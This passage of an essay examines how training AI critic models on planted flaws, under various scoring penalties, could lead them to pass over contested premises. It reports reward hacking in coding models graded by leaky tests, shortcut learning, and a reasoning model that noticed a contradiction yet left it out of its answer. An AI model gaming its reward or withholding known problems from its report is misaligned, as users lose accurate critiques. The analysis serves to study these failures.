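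The models are also well out of date, and legal questions with official answers are much easier to mark than philosophical ones. A similar count for philosophy would need newer models and judges who disagree about the conclusions. It would also need a rule for separating an argument's premises from its inferences. Without one, the same errors could be reported as mostly bad premises or mostly bad inferences.

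## How could training on undisputed flaws teach a critic to pass over premises?

Suppose a trainer has a set of arguments like version B, with every planted flaw labeled. Some also contain contested premises, which are unlabeled because the judges could not agree about them. During training, the critic will sometimes object to one of these premises, and the trainer needs a rule for scoring the objection.

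### When does an objection pay?

The simplest rule gives the critic 1 point for each objection, or flag, that matches a labelled flaw, and takes away λ points for each flag that doesn't. If p is the probability that a given spot carries a label, flagging it earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average. Staying silent earns nothing. Flagging therefore pays only when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, for example, the critic gains by flagging a spot only if the spot is more likely than not to be labeled.

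*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for tests in which a model may answer "I don't know". The tester chooses a confidence threshold t and charges t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only if the model is more than t confident. A threshold of 75% implies a penalty of 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.)

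In those tests, p is the probability that an answer is correct, but for the critic it is only the probability that somebody labelled the spot. The table shows how this affects two kinds of objection, using invented probabilities of 0.9 for an obvious inferential slip and 0.01 for a contested premise.

| Cost of an unmatched flag (λ) | Flagging pays if p exceeds | Average score for flagging the slip | Average score for flagging the premise |
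|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.89 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.98 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | −2.96 |

The formula doesn't measure how bad the premise is. Even if the argument depends on the premise, and the premise is unsupported and probably false, the critic would lose points for objecting to it if trainers don't label premises of that kind.

A reader would value the objection differently. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) values each comment from a later OpenAI code reviewer as the probability that it is correct times what a correct comment saves, minus the effort of checking it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the harm done by a false alarm. Suppose an objection to a premise has an 80% chance of being correct, a correct objection saves 1 point, checking it takes 0.1 points of effort and a false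 alarm does 0.5 points of harm. The objection is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6 points to the reader. If λ is also 0.5 and nobody labels such premises, the critic loses about 0.5 points in training for the same objection.

Even a small penalty can discourage objections. In the earlier example, where three judges had to be unanimous, each contested principle had a probability of 0.05³, or 0.000125, of keeping its label. If the team leaves the rejected principles in the texts without labels, a penalty of about 1/8,000 of a point is enough to cancel the expected gain from objecting to them.

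If λ is zero, the incentive is the opposite, because flags never lose points. A critic can then catch every labelled flaw by flagging every sentence. The same arguments and labels can therefore train a critic to pass over contested premises or to flag all of them, depending on λ.

Trainers may never set λ explicitly, but something in their procedure usually has the same effect. The contractors who rated CriticGPT's training critiques marked nitpicks and fake problems, which works like a positive λ. After training, OpenAI partly offset this with a search procedure that generated many critiques of the same code. The procedure chose the critique with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage highlighted as a problem. In the simple formula, a bonus of b points per flag lowers the threshold to (λ − b)/(1 + λ), so once b reaches λ, nearly everything is worth flagging.

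A bonus leads the critic to list more objections, but it doesn't determine which ones. If the reward model scores an objection to premise 3 about as low as a complaint about a comma, the critic is as likely to add the complaint as the objection.

The best value of λ also depends on how the critique will be used. Trębacz and colleagues accept that their deployed reviewer misses some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For automatic checks during training, they prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. A team that reused one set of philosophical labels for both purposes could end up with both missed flaws and false alarms.

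Real models follow thresholds only loosely. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, a Google model, shifted gradually from answering to abstaining as its confidence fell, and was more likely to abstain than answer below about 39%, even without instructions about when to abstain. When the instructions named a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight relative to that threshold. A critic trained with a modest λ would probably still object to contested premises occasionally, but less often than before.

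### When the data contain no contested premises

A more careful team could throw out every text that contains a contested premise. Training would then neither penalize nor reward the critic for objecting to a premise like Singer's.

After training on texts like version B, the critic might have learned to report any serious fault, or only steps that don't follow. Under either rule, it would catch the flaw in version B and get the same score on every other text in the set. On version A, however, a critic that looks for any serious fault would examine premise 3 and might raise Arthur's objection, while one that looks only for bad steps would report only that the conclusion follows.

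Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions instead of their shapes. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller, so nothing in the training pictures showed that the network was supposed to use shape.

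Geirhos and colleagues also describe how the language model BERT did better than chance at picking the correct line of argument in one dataset just by detecting the word "not".

The comparison with critics is imperfect, because a star's position has nothing to do with its being a star, whereas checking inferences is part of criticising an argument. A critic that did only this would have learned part of the job properly. But its trainer could mistakenly conclude from a high score that it had learned the whole job, like someone who tested the star network only on the familiar layout.

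D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models may behave very differently elsewhere, and something as arbitrary as a random seed can affect which one the process produces.

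In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated various professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The standard test did not reveal that some models relied on gender much more than others.

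BERT is tiny by current standards, but newer language models have the same problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that some of their high scores come from accidental links between a sentence's grammar and its topic, though it could not confirm that the suspected training data were responsible in GPT-4o and Llama 4.

However, models do not learn every shortcut that fits their data. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents with reinforcement learning that could search the web or run Python code. When a search-related cue appeared in the factual training questions, the agent learned to search whenever it saw the cue, even on maths problems. When a code-related cue appeared in the maths training problems instead, the agent hardly learned to misuse Python, although the data were just as unbalanced. So a critic may not learn the rule "report only bad steps" even if it fits a set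 of planted flaws.

The pretrained model a critic starts from may matter more than anything in the fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models, identical except for their random seeds, on statements about the positions of cities. They then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines connecting cities. In each fine-tuning problem, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the hardest test mixed the two groups.

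On new problems of the familiar kind, the median model was right 89% of the time. On the mixed problems, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and models that failed there did as well on the familiar problems as models that succeeded. The pretraining seed had a much larger effect than the fine-tuning seed. These were small models in an artificial world, but if critics are similar, a high score on planted flaws is weak evidence of how they treat premises, and two teams that trained on identical planted flaws could get different critics because they started from different base models.

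A trainer can supply some of the missing information in words. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) argues that a few labelled examples may not separate the intended rule from a misleading one even when a plain description of the task can. An instruction to assess the premises as well as the inferences would rule out the narrower reading of the planted flaws. Critics can respond to such guidance. Trębacz and colleagues found that instructions could make their code reviewer share as many findings as possible instead of only the most critical issues.

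### When "clean" examples contain contested premises

A trainer who used only flawed arguments would teach the critic that every text has a flaw, so the training set also needs clean examples, for which the best critique reports nothing. The trainer might well mark Version A as clean, because it is valid, comes from a famous article, and has no planted flaw. A critic that raises Arthur's objection to premise 3 would then lose λ points every time.

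The two rules now score differently on the data, and the wrong one scores better. A critic that looks for any serious fault will sometimes lose points on version A, but one that looks only for bad steps never will.

This can happen in flawed texts too. Suppose a trainer takes a longer extract from Singer's article, leaves premise 3 unchanged, and plants a slip two paragraphs later. A critique that mentions only the slip earns 1 point, while one that also questions premise 3 earns 1 − λ.

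Changing the scoring rule does not help if the labels stay the same. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Scout to check the work of AI agents step by step. They multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout leaves alone by the share of incorrect steps that it catches, so a verifier that marks every step correct, or every step incorrect, scores zero. They had considered averaging the two shares, but a verifier that marked every step correct would then have scored 0.5 without catching anything.

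If version B's three premises are labelled correct and its final step incorrect, this rule gives a score of 1 to a critic that flags only the final step. If the critic also objects to one premise, the score falls to two thirds. For a run with no labelled mistakes, Scout earns points only for calling every step correct and for a correct overall verdict. A critic trained this way with version A as a clean example would get nothing if it raised a single objection to premise 3. The rule suits Rahman and colleagues' data because human annotators had marked each step as correct or incorrect. It would not suit data in which "correct" only means that nobody planted a flaw there.

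D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, where the model that scores best in training is bound to go wrong elsewhere. Structural failure should give models trained in the same way the same defect, whereas underspecified models should differ. This suggests a rough check for critics. If critics trained with different seeds all ignore premise 3, training probably punished objections to premises, but if only some ignore it, training probably neither rewarded nor punished those objections. The check isn't conclusive, because critics built on one base model may share its habits even if training never punished such objections.

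Research on coding agents suggests what can happen when training withholds reward from good work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined programming tasks whose automatic tests reject some correct solutions. On 142 of these tasks, 706 of 3,613 solutions that had earned no reward passed once the faulty checks were removed. Three training runs on cleaned-up tasks improved the agent by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 2.3 points for three runs on the original tasks.

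There were only six runs, and the agents still improved on the flawed data. But the faulty tests presumably rejected many different kinds of correct solutions, so the agents had no common pattern to learn. A trainer who marks texts like version A as clean repeatedly penalises the same kind of objection, which is much easier to learn from.

### When the critic detects the editing

A critic could also learn to find the sentence that was changed, even if it can't tell what is wrong with the argument. Version B makes this easy. Singer's principle probably appears many times in a language model's pretraining data, so the reversed wording would look unusual even to a model that could not follow the logic. Once the critic has found the odd sentence, it only has to explain the problem, which is easier than searching the whole text for it. It would not flag a problem in version A, where premise 3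 keeps its familiar meaning and most of its familiar wording.

A critic that responds to signs of editing would miss both bad inferences and doubtful premises in unedited text. It might catch the flaw in version B but miss the one in the argument for giving only £5, which appears in Singer's original article. It might also object to a harmless but clumsy paraphrase of premise 3. Sensitivity to editing could therefore explain why a critic does badly on ordinary texts in general, but not why it would catch ordinary bad inferences far more often than ordinary premise defects.

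CriticGPT does not seem to have depended much on traces of editing. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise tampered code, and these improved steadily with size, so a large critic might notice traces that a small model misses. But in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Traces of editing could be a bigger problem in philosophy, where well-known arguments have a more or less standard wording that a model may remember.

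### Would a real critic behave like this?

OpenAI rewarded CriticGPT for writing critiques that contractors would rank highly, not for matching labels. A contractor who had just planted a flaw in Singer's argument could still rank a critique first because it made a good objection to premise 3.

This contradicts the derivation's assumption that a flag receives no reward unless it matches a label. The relevant p would be the probability that a rater accepts the objection, whether or not anyone planted the fault. If half the raters accept Arthur's objection, raising it has a positive expected reward whenever λ is below 1, so the critic has no incentive to omit premise 3.

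Raters recognise unplanted faults when a critic points them out. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The comparison is somewhat biased in the critic's favour, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

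The objection is right about how OpenAI scored critiques, but raters might favour planted flaws anyway. They can see a description of the planted flaw, so they may prefer a critique that matches it exactly to one that disputes premise 3. They also can't reward an objection that no critic has written. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT, without the search procedure, learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, even though its raters were free to reward it for finding them.

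Pretraining is another reason for optimism. Language models are trained on a great deal of philosophy, including many attacks on Singer's principle. Even before any training on planted flaws, a model could probably explain why some people think the principle is too demanding. A few thousand planted flaws are a small addition to that data. The derivation assumes that a critic flags a premise only if the reward encourages it to, but a pretrained model may do so anyway, because objecting to premises is a large part of criticism in the philosophy it was trained on.

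This is a good answer if the training data contain no contested premises, since nothing then discourages the habit. It is much weaker if the clean examples include texts like version A. A model that knows Arthur's objection and raises it will then lose points repeatedly, so it has more to unlearn than a model that never objected to premise 3.

A model can lose a habit in training and still keep the knowledge behind it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models to write programs and graded them with tests that some wrong programs could pass. The models wrote programs in groups, and in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so training encouraged only wrong programs in those groups. Even so, an exploratory analysis found no sign that the models learned new kinds of mistake. The paper describes the mistakes as "selected, not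 taught", meaning that training changed how often existing mistakes appeared among the accepted programs.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, reached a similar conclusion about models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In multiple-choice tests, most models relied largely on a few internal components that were already there after pretraining. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without such hints was enough to activate those components in chat format.

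If training on planted flaws works in the same way, a critic that has stopped objecting to premises may still be able to object to them. The derivation explains what the critic writes when asked for a critique in the training format, but it doesn't show that the critic would also pass over premises in response to other requests. For example, the critic might name premise 3 if asked which premise of version A an opponent would reject.

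That would help a developer who wanted to recover the ability to question premises, but it would help an ordinary reader less. If 200 unrelated examples can change which of its abilities a model uses in a chat, several thousand planted flaws could change which objections a critic raises. A reader who gets a clean report on version A may see no reason to ask separately about its premises.

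## What do experiments show about critics trained on planted errors?

Nobody appears to have published the most direct experiment, which would train a critic only on arguments like version B and then test it on arguments like version A. An obscure or very recent attempt may exist. The closest studies are about arithmetic, Sudoku, computer code, tables and debates, and none measures how a trained critic treats a contested premise.

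These experiments can still test parts of the explanation. Practice on planted errors is unlikely to help a model with doubtful premises if it doesn't even help the model find real errors of the same kind. If the practice carries over to other subjects and kinds of error, the skew may be weaker than the scoring rule suggests.

### From planted errors to real ones

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, borrowed an idea from self-driving cars. Engineers had trained a driving system on simulated views from slightly off course, so that it learned to steer back into its lane. Wu and colleagues hoped that language models would learn to recover from their own mistakes if their training data contained synthetic errors.

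The researchers used three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and two tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. The models learned from worked solutions, 80% of which were entirely correct. In the rest, the researchers replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. Training rewarded the models for producing the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step.

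To make the planted errors realistic, Wu and colleagues studied the mistakes that such models made and wrote a program, called an injector, to imitate them. For example, it might carry a one when a column added up to only nine. To test it, they collected 100 faulty multiplications and had it generate 10,000 wrong steps for each. At least one of these steps matched the real mistake exactly in 95% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99% for Gemma 3 and 96% for Llama 3.2. They do not report a similar check for Sudoku.

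To test the trained models, researchers cut off a faulty solution just after its first wrong step and let the model continue. The wrong step was either planted by the injector or a real mistake made by a twin of the model that had trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Recognised planted errors | Recognised real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
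| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last row, the improvement in checking was limited. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the planted multiplication errors but only 40% of the real ones, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake. Training on planted errors also did little to improve final answers. It added less than five percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it added about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 but nothing for Gemma 3.

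A model can catch a wrong sum planted by a program but miss the same kind of wrong sum made by a copy of itself. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between planted errors and real ones, which depend on the context in a way that random errors do not. A planted error can fall on a step that the model finds easy, so its own calculation contradicts the error. When the error is real, the copy has already got that step wrong, and the model may well make the same mistake when it checks. Wu and colleagues similarly note that a model that repeats its error seems to treat the wrong step as the most likely one.

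If this is the main reason, the result mostly applies to models checking their own work, and a critic that differed from the writer would have less trouble. The problem could still arise in philosophy when similar models write and criticise an argument, because the critic might not question a premise that it would be likely to write itself.

Qwen2.5's better result in multiplication is hard to interpret. The planted errors may have helped more because they were closer to its real ones. The injector assigned Qwen2.5's exact mistake a probability above 15% in 70% of cases, compared with 30% for Gemma 3. But Qwen2.5 may also just have been better at arithmetic, since it got 92% of its answers right after training on clean solutions, far more than any other model.

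Wu and colleagues also wondered whether multiplication was a bad test, because checking a step takes about as much work as doing it. They added Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one, but Qwen2.5 recognised far fewer real errors in Sudoku than in multiplication.

All of these errors are bad calculations or bad moves, so the experiment doesn't test whether practice on inferences helps with premises. The setup is also very different from a large critic reading prose. But it shows that a model can miss real errors even when the planted errors it trained on copy their surface features almost perfectly.

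### A critic trained on planted mistakes in tables

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*. They trained critics to read a table, a question about it and part of another model's answer, and then decide whether the answer misquoted the table or left out something it needed.

One experiment compared two critics trained from the same model, Qwen3-4B. The first learned from real mistakes made by a larger Qwen model, with the faulty passages marked by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The second learned from planted mistakes. A program started with a correct answer and swapped the value the answer relied on with another from the same row or column of the table, deleted the row containing that value, or dropped an item from a list in the answer.

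Yang and colleagues then tested the critics on 3,600 passages, half of them with errors, from three models and three sets of questions. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a critic finds most of the errors and is usually right when it reports one. The untrained model scored 69.5%, and the critic trained on real mistakes scored 78.2%. That critic improved in every setting, including on financial tables that looked quite different from its training data.

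The critic trained on planted mistakes improved when either the dataset or the model that wrote the answers was the same as in training. Its performance fell on the financial tables and on answers from Llama 4 Scout, a different kind of model. Yang and colleagues suspect it had learned quirks of the planted errors.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the critic trained on real mistakes, because Sonnet 3.7 marked both that critic's training data and the test passages, although it had the correct answers only for the test. Still, Sonnet's marking was fairly reliable. Three human annotators checked 100 of its verdicts and accepted about 93% on average.

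A misquoted table is a premise defect because the answer starts from a false claim about the table, though it may reason correctly from there. The study therefore shows that planted flaws can teach a critic to check some premises, at least in familiar settings. But these premises are more like the number of refugees in Singer's article, which anyone can look up, than like his moral principle.

Yang and colleagues also found that Sonnet 3.7 missed more errors when it did not have the correct answer. In one example, the task was to name the country with the most silver medals. The table listed the Soviet Union with seven gold medals and three silver, but the answer being checked gave it seven silver. Without the correct answer, Sonnet accepted the seven as a reasonable reading of an oddly formatted cell. When given the correct answer, Sweden, it recognized that the seven belonged in the gold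 column.

A critic model reviewing philosophy has no answer key to alert it to a possible error. If a strong model can accept a false claim about a table it can see, it could even more easily accept a smoothly written premise about what people ought to do.

### CriticGPT and errors that nobody planted

The main optimistic evidence comes from CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues report that on code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT answers, mostly non-code, that contractors had rated flawless.

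This result is much better than the one Wu and colleagues got, and there are several possible reasons. GPT-4 was far larger than their models. People rather than a program planted most of CriticGPT's bugs, and they tested each bug against an existing critic. CriticGPT also trained on whole critiques that raters had compared, while Wu and colleagues taught their models one fixed sentence to announce a mistake. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matter.

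The 63% figure measures raters' preference, which is not quite the same as finding bugs. A rater can prefer a critique because it is clearer or more thorough, even when both critiques mention the same bug. The result is still evidence against the idea that a critic trained on planted faults can find only planted faults.

The errors outside code are more relevant here, because many non-coding tasks depend on facts and interpretation. A critic that had learned only to look for broken code would have found few of these errors. But the comparison with a second contractor doesn't show how much of the critic's skill came from training on planted bugs and how much GPT-4 already had.

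A reported problem also counted as a success only if people accepted it, so the test was filtered for agreement, just as the training data was. The hundreds of errors are therefore good evidence that a critic can find undisputed faults in unfamiliar material, but weak evidence about contested premises.

CriticGPT's tendency to omit errors that were rare among the planted bugs is evidence for the opposite view. Its training seems to have left it able to criticise unfamiliar material but shifted its attention towards familiar kinds of fault, and such a shift is enough to produce the skew.

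### Does practice with one kind of fault help with another?

Some work from 2026 suggests that critical skill carries over between subjects. *World Models in Words* is the most relevant because it tested a model on kinds of planted error that were not in its training data. It tuned a model that reads both images and text to prefer physically valid descriptions over descriptions with planted errors. Given a pair, the model picked the valid description 79% of the time when the error was of an unfamiliar kind, and 71% of the time when the original model had made the error on its own.

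Guessing would give 50%, so the model had learned something that applied beyond its training errors. The loss of eight points is also much smaller than most of the losses in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The paper attributes the loss to natural errors being more ambiguous and involving several steps at once. If ambiguity is the problem, contested premises should be harder still, because it is unclear whether anything is wrong at all.

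Choosing between two descriptions is also easier than writing a critique. A model may pick the better description when the other has an obviously false premise, yet be unable to find the weakness in the better one when given it alone.

*CritICL* (2026) gives a model critiques of typical mistakes while it works on a problem, instead of retraining it. On two maths benchmarks, the model averaged 59.7% with critiques from maths problems and 58.4% with critiques from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A mixture gave 59.5%. The paper suggests that some failures, such as incorrect assumptions, missing constraints and skipped steps, are common to both subjects.

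That list includes faults in premises as well as inferences, which is encouraging. But the scores measure how many problems the model solved, not which faults it could point out in someone else's solution. A maths critique such as "you assumed the triangle was right-angled" is also easier to check than most objections to premises in philosophy, because the reader can see whether the problem gives the right angle.

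Some evidence from inside the models suggests a general tendency to look for errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity associated with error detection in one set of maths problems, then strengthened or weakened it while models checked solutions from harder sets. Strengthening it raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model by up to about 5 percentage points, while weakening it lowered accuracy by about 16.

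Training on planted flaws might strengthen a similar tendency in a critic of arguments. If the tendency is to check everything more carefully, that would help with premises. But all the problems in this experiment came from maths, where checking more carefully usually means checking whether the next step follows, so the result would be the same even if the tendency had nothing to do with doubting premises.

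Recent models may need little training on planted errors to find formal flaws. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) used 112 short texts that people had turned into argument graphs, diagrams showing which statements support or attack others. They planted one structural defect at a time and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had no special training as a critic, to review each graph three times.

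The defects included missing entries, duplicate labels, links to statements that did not exist, and circles in which statements supported each other. The model found 97% of the circles in all three reviews. For the other kinds, the figure was between 93% and 100%.

The graphs had only three to ten nodes, and a circular argument is much easier to see in a diagram than in a long essay. Still, at least 93% of the planted defects of every kind in this study would be too easy under OpenAI's rule that an existing critic should miss a planted bug at least once in three attempts. To teach a current model something new, a trainer would have to plant subtler bad inferences or turn to premises.

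### Do models challenge a premise when nobody asks them to?

The studies so far don't show how readily a model questions premises before it is trained as a critic. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called PCBench, which contains 1,200 maths problems with planted flaws at three levels of difficulty.

In a simple example, a model is told that a library has 50 books, of which half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish. It is also told that 20% are in German, and is asked how many are in Spanish. The model can answer 20 without comment, or it can point out that the two figures for German books contradict each other.

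Li and colleagues gave each problem to 15 models, with and without an instruction to check the premises for errors. Another model, o3-mini, judged whether each answer identified the flaw. The table shows some of the results. The models marked "yes" write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Long reasoning | Reported the flaw unprompted | Reported it when told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
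| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | Yes | 35.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | No | 24.7% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | No | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 4.0% | 74.2% |

Every model reported far more flaws when told to look for them. The change was largest for o4-mini, which reported almost none without the instruction and about three quarters with it. So a low score without the instruction often reflects how the model interprets the task rather than an inability to detect the flaws.

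Better reasoning did not reliably lead to better criticism. Qwen3-235B reported more flaws unprompted when it used its thinking mode, but DeepSeek-V3 beat every reasoning model, and two of OpenAI's reasoning models ranked near the bottom. Something similar may be true in philosophy, where extended reasoning barely helps models judge critiques.

One of DeepSeek-R1's answers suggests why. In the problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the amount she used is also given as 182 yards. The model's reasoning returned to this contradiction repeatedly, then ignored the fraction. Its final answer used 182 yards and did not mention the contradiction. On the easier flawed problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.7 times as much as it did on the originals, so it often did extra work that didn't benefit the reader.

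A critic could do the same with a doubtful premise. It might recall Arthur's objection, decide that the text's author was entitled to assume the principle, and report that the argument is valid. Anyone who read only the critique would conclude that the critic had missed the objection. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards models more for completing a task than for questioning it. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

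An ordinary critic is already told to look for faults, so it should do better than these unprompted scores, and the prompted scores are probably a better guide to what it could do. Even when prompted, the models left between a fifth and a half of the flaws unreported in maths, where nobody disputes that a contradiction is a flaw. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

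PCBench also provides some evidence against the skew. Two of its four kinds of flaw are mistakes in the steps of a partly or fully worked solution, not premise defects in the sense used here. The models were best at reporting direct contradictions between premises. They did worse when one statement contradicted something that followed from several others, and worst when they had to continue a solution with a wrong step.

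So in this test models challenged premises more readily than bad steps. The design of the test could explain this, since a model that has to continue someone's solution has a reason to accept the steps so far, and the contradictions were often visible on the surface. The result therefore doesn't show that models naturally prefer to criticise premises. But if a trained critic shows a skew toward inferential errors, that skew need not be something every language model starts with. A researcher would have to test the same model before and after training to find out whether training produced it.

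Unlike a contested premise, all of these flaws can be found from the text alone. A model can find the contradiction in the library problem by comparing two sentences. Premise 3 of version A contradicts nothing else in Singer's argument, so a critic that questions it has to bring in something from outside, such as a case in which the principle requires too much. PCBench does not measure that skill, and a model that is careless about numbers could still be good at it.

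### Can models tell whether an argument has support?

To criticise a premise well, a model needs to recognise which statements are premises and what they support. De Wynter and Yuan (2026) report in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* that models can debate persuasively but fail to show that they understand argument quality or whether an argument has supporting premises.

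The study's 2025 preprint describes 51 debates on subjects such as whether cats are better than dogs and whether cannabis should be legal in the UK. Most were between a person and a language model, and 13 were between two models. Five professional annotators rated the arguments, recording, for example, whether a speaker gave any reasons, whether the reasons were relevant, and whether they made the conclusion more likely. Four other models rated the same transcripts.

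The annotators agreed closely about the arguments, averaging 0.86 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question, and the best average was about 0.3. The percentage of matching ratings looked better, at up to 81%, but mainly because a model that keeps choosing the most common rating will often be right.

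When asked whether a speaker had given reasons for a claim, the annotators usually found that the speaker had, but all four models most often answered that the speaker had not. The models were overlooking support that people could see, rather than overlooking weaknesses in that support. A critic with this habit would flag decent arguments as unsupported, which is closer to over-flagging than to neglecting contested premises.

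de Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models do not understand the debates. That is a stronger claim than the ratings support. A model can also disagree with annotators because it applies a stricter standard of what counts as a reason, or because it handles a long transcript badly. And the models that debated were ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, while the models that rated the debates were different ones, so the study doesn't show that a single model was persuasive and confused at the same time.

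The weaker conclusion still matters for critics because a critique is itself an argument, and a model's ability to produce a convincing argument is not good evidence that it can assess one. In a separate part of the study, 62% of listeners who did not know an AI was involved reported changing their minds after hearing a debate, compared with about 34% of those who knew that at least one speaker was an AI. Readers could be similarly impressed by an objection that misses the point.

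An older experiment shows how a test can give a false impression that a model understands premises. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, in which a model reads a short argument, such as one that felons should be allowed to vote, and chooses which of two statements is consistent with it. The correct statement typically supplies a premise the argument left out, so the task looks like a good test of whether a model can find unstated premises.

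BERT did well on this test by detecting words such as "not". Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that these words appeared more often in the correct statements. When they made a mirror image of each item, so that the words no longer indicated which answer was correct, BERT did no better than chance.

Current models are much more capable than BERT and probably wouldn't need such a crude trick, but trainers could still reward one by accident. If most of the planted premise defects are overstatements, a critic could do well by objecting to words like "always" and "nobody". It would seem to assess premises, but it would object to the true claim "nobody is older than their own mother" and ignore Singer's principle, which contains none of those words.

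### What the existing test sets leave out

Testing for the skew would require texts in which experts had marked doubtful premises as well as bad steps. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) is one of the more careful collections of annotated errors. Its purpose, close to OpenAI's, is to test whether models can help people check work that is difficult to verify. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains questions with long solutions, and experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or identified the specific errors in its reasoning.

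This helps measure whether a critic finds the right fault, because the critic has to do more than notice a wrong answer. Solutions to the medical and scientific questions can contain false premises as well as bad inferences. For example, a solution might misstate what a drug does and then reason correctly from that mistake.

But experts in these subjects can usually say whether a solution is right. The collection does not cover moral or political philosophy, and its annotations have no way to mark a step that competent experts would accept or reject depending on their other views. A critic could find every annotated error in all five datasets and still either pass over premise 3 or object to every premise in Singer's article.

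Even when the planted flaws are undisputed, the ground-truth labels for what deserves an objection can be wrong. Bąba and Chudziak gave Gemini the 112 graphs in which they had planted no flaws, and it raised 261 objections. Of these, 218 were about the labels for argument type, such as "argument from expert opinion." The researchers had assigned those type labels mechanically, and they judged the objections to them largely correct.

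They therefore counted only objections to the parts of the graphs that human annotators had checked. By that count, the model wrongly objected to 11 of the 112 graphs, or about 10%. Treating every objection to an unaltered graph as a false alarm would have penalised the model for finding a real fault that they had accidentally introduced.

The researchers could tell good objections from bad ones because they knew which parts of each graph people had checked. An unaltered philosophical argument may have no such record, so a test, like training, could count an objection to premise 3 as a false alarm.

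## What happens when a critic flags every premise that can be disputed?

Premise 3 of version A deserves a critic's attention, but a critic could also object to the other two. Premise 1 is that suffering and death from hunger are bad, and someone who thinks nothing is really good or bad would reject it. Premise 2 is that donations can prevent some of that suffering at modest cost, and someone who thinks foreign aid mostly props up bad governments would reject that. A critic that has learned to object to premises might therefore report all three as flaws.

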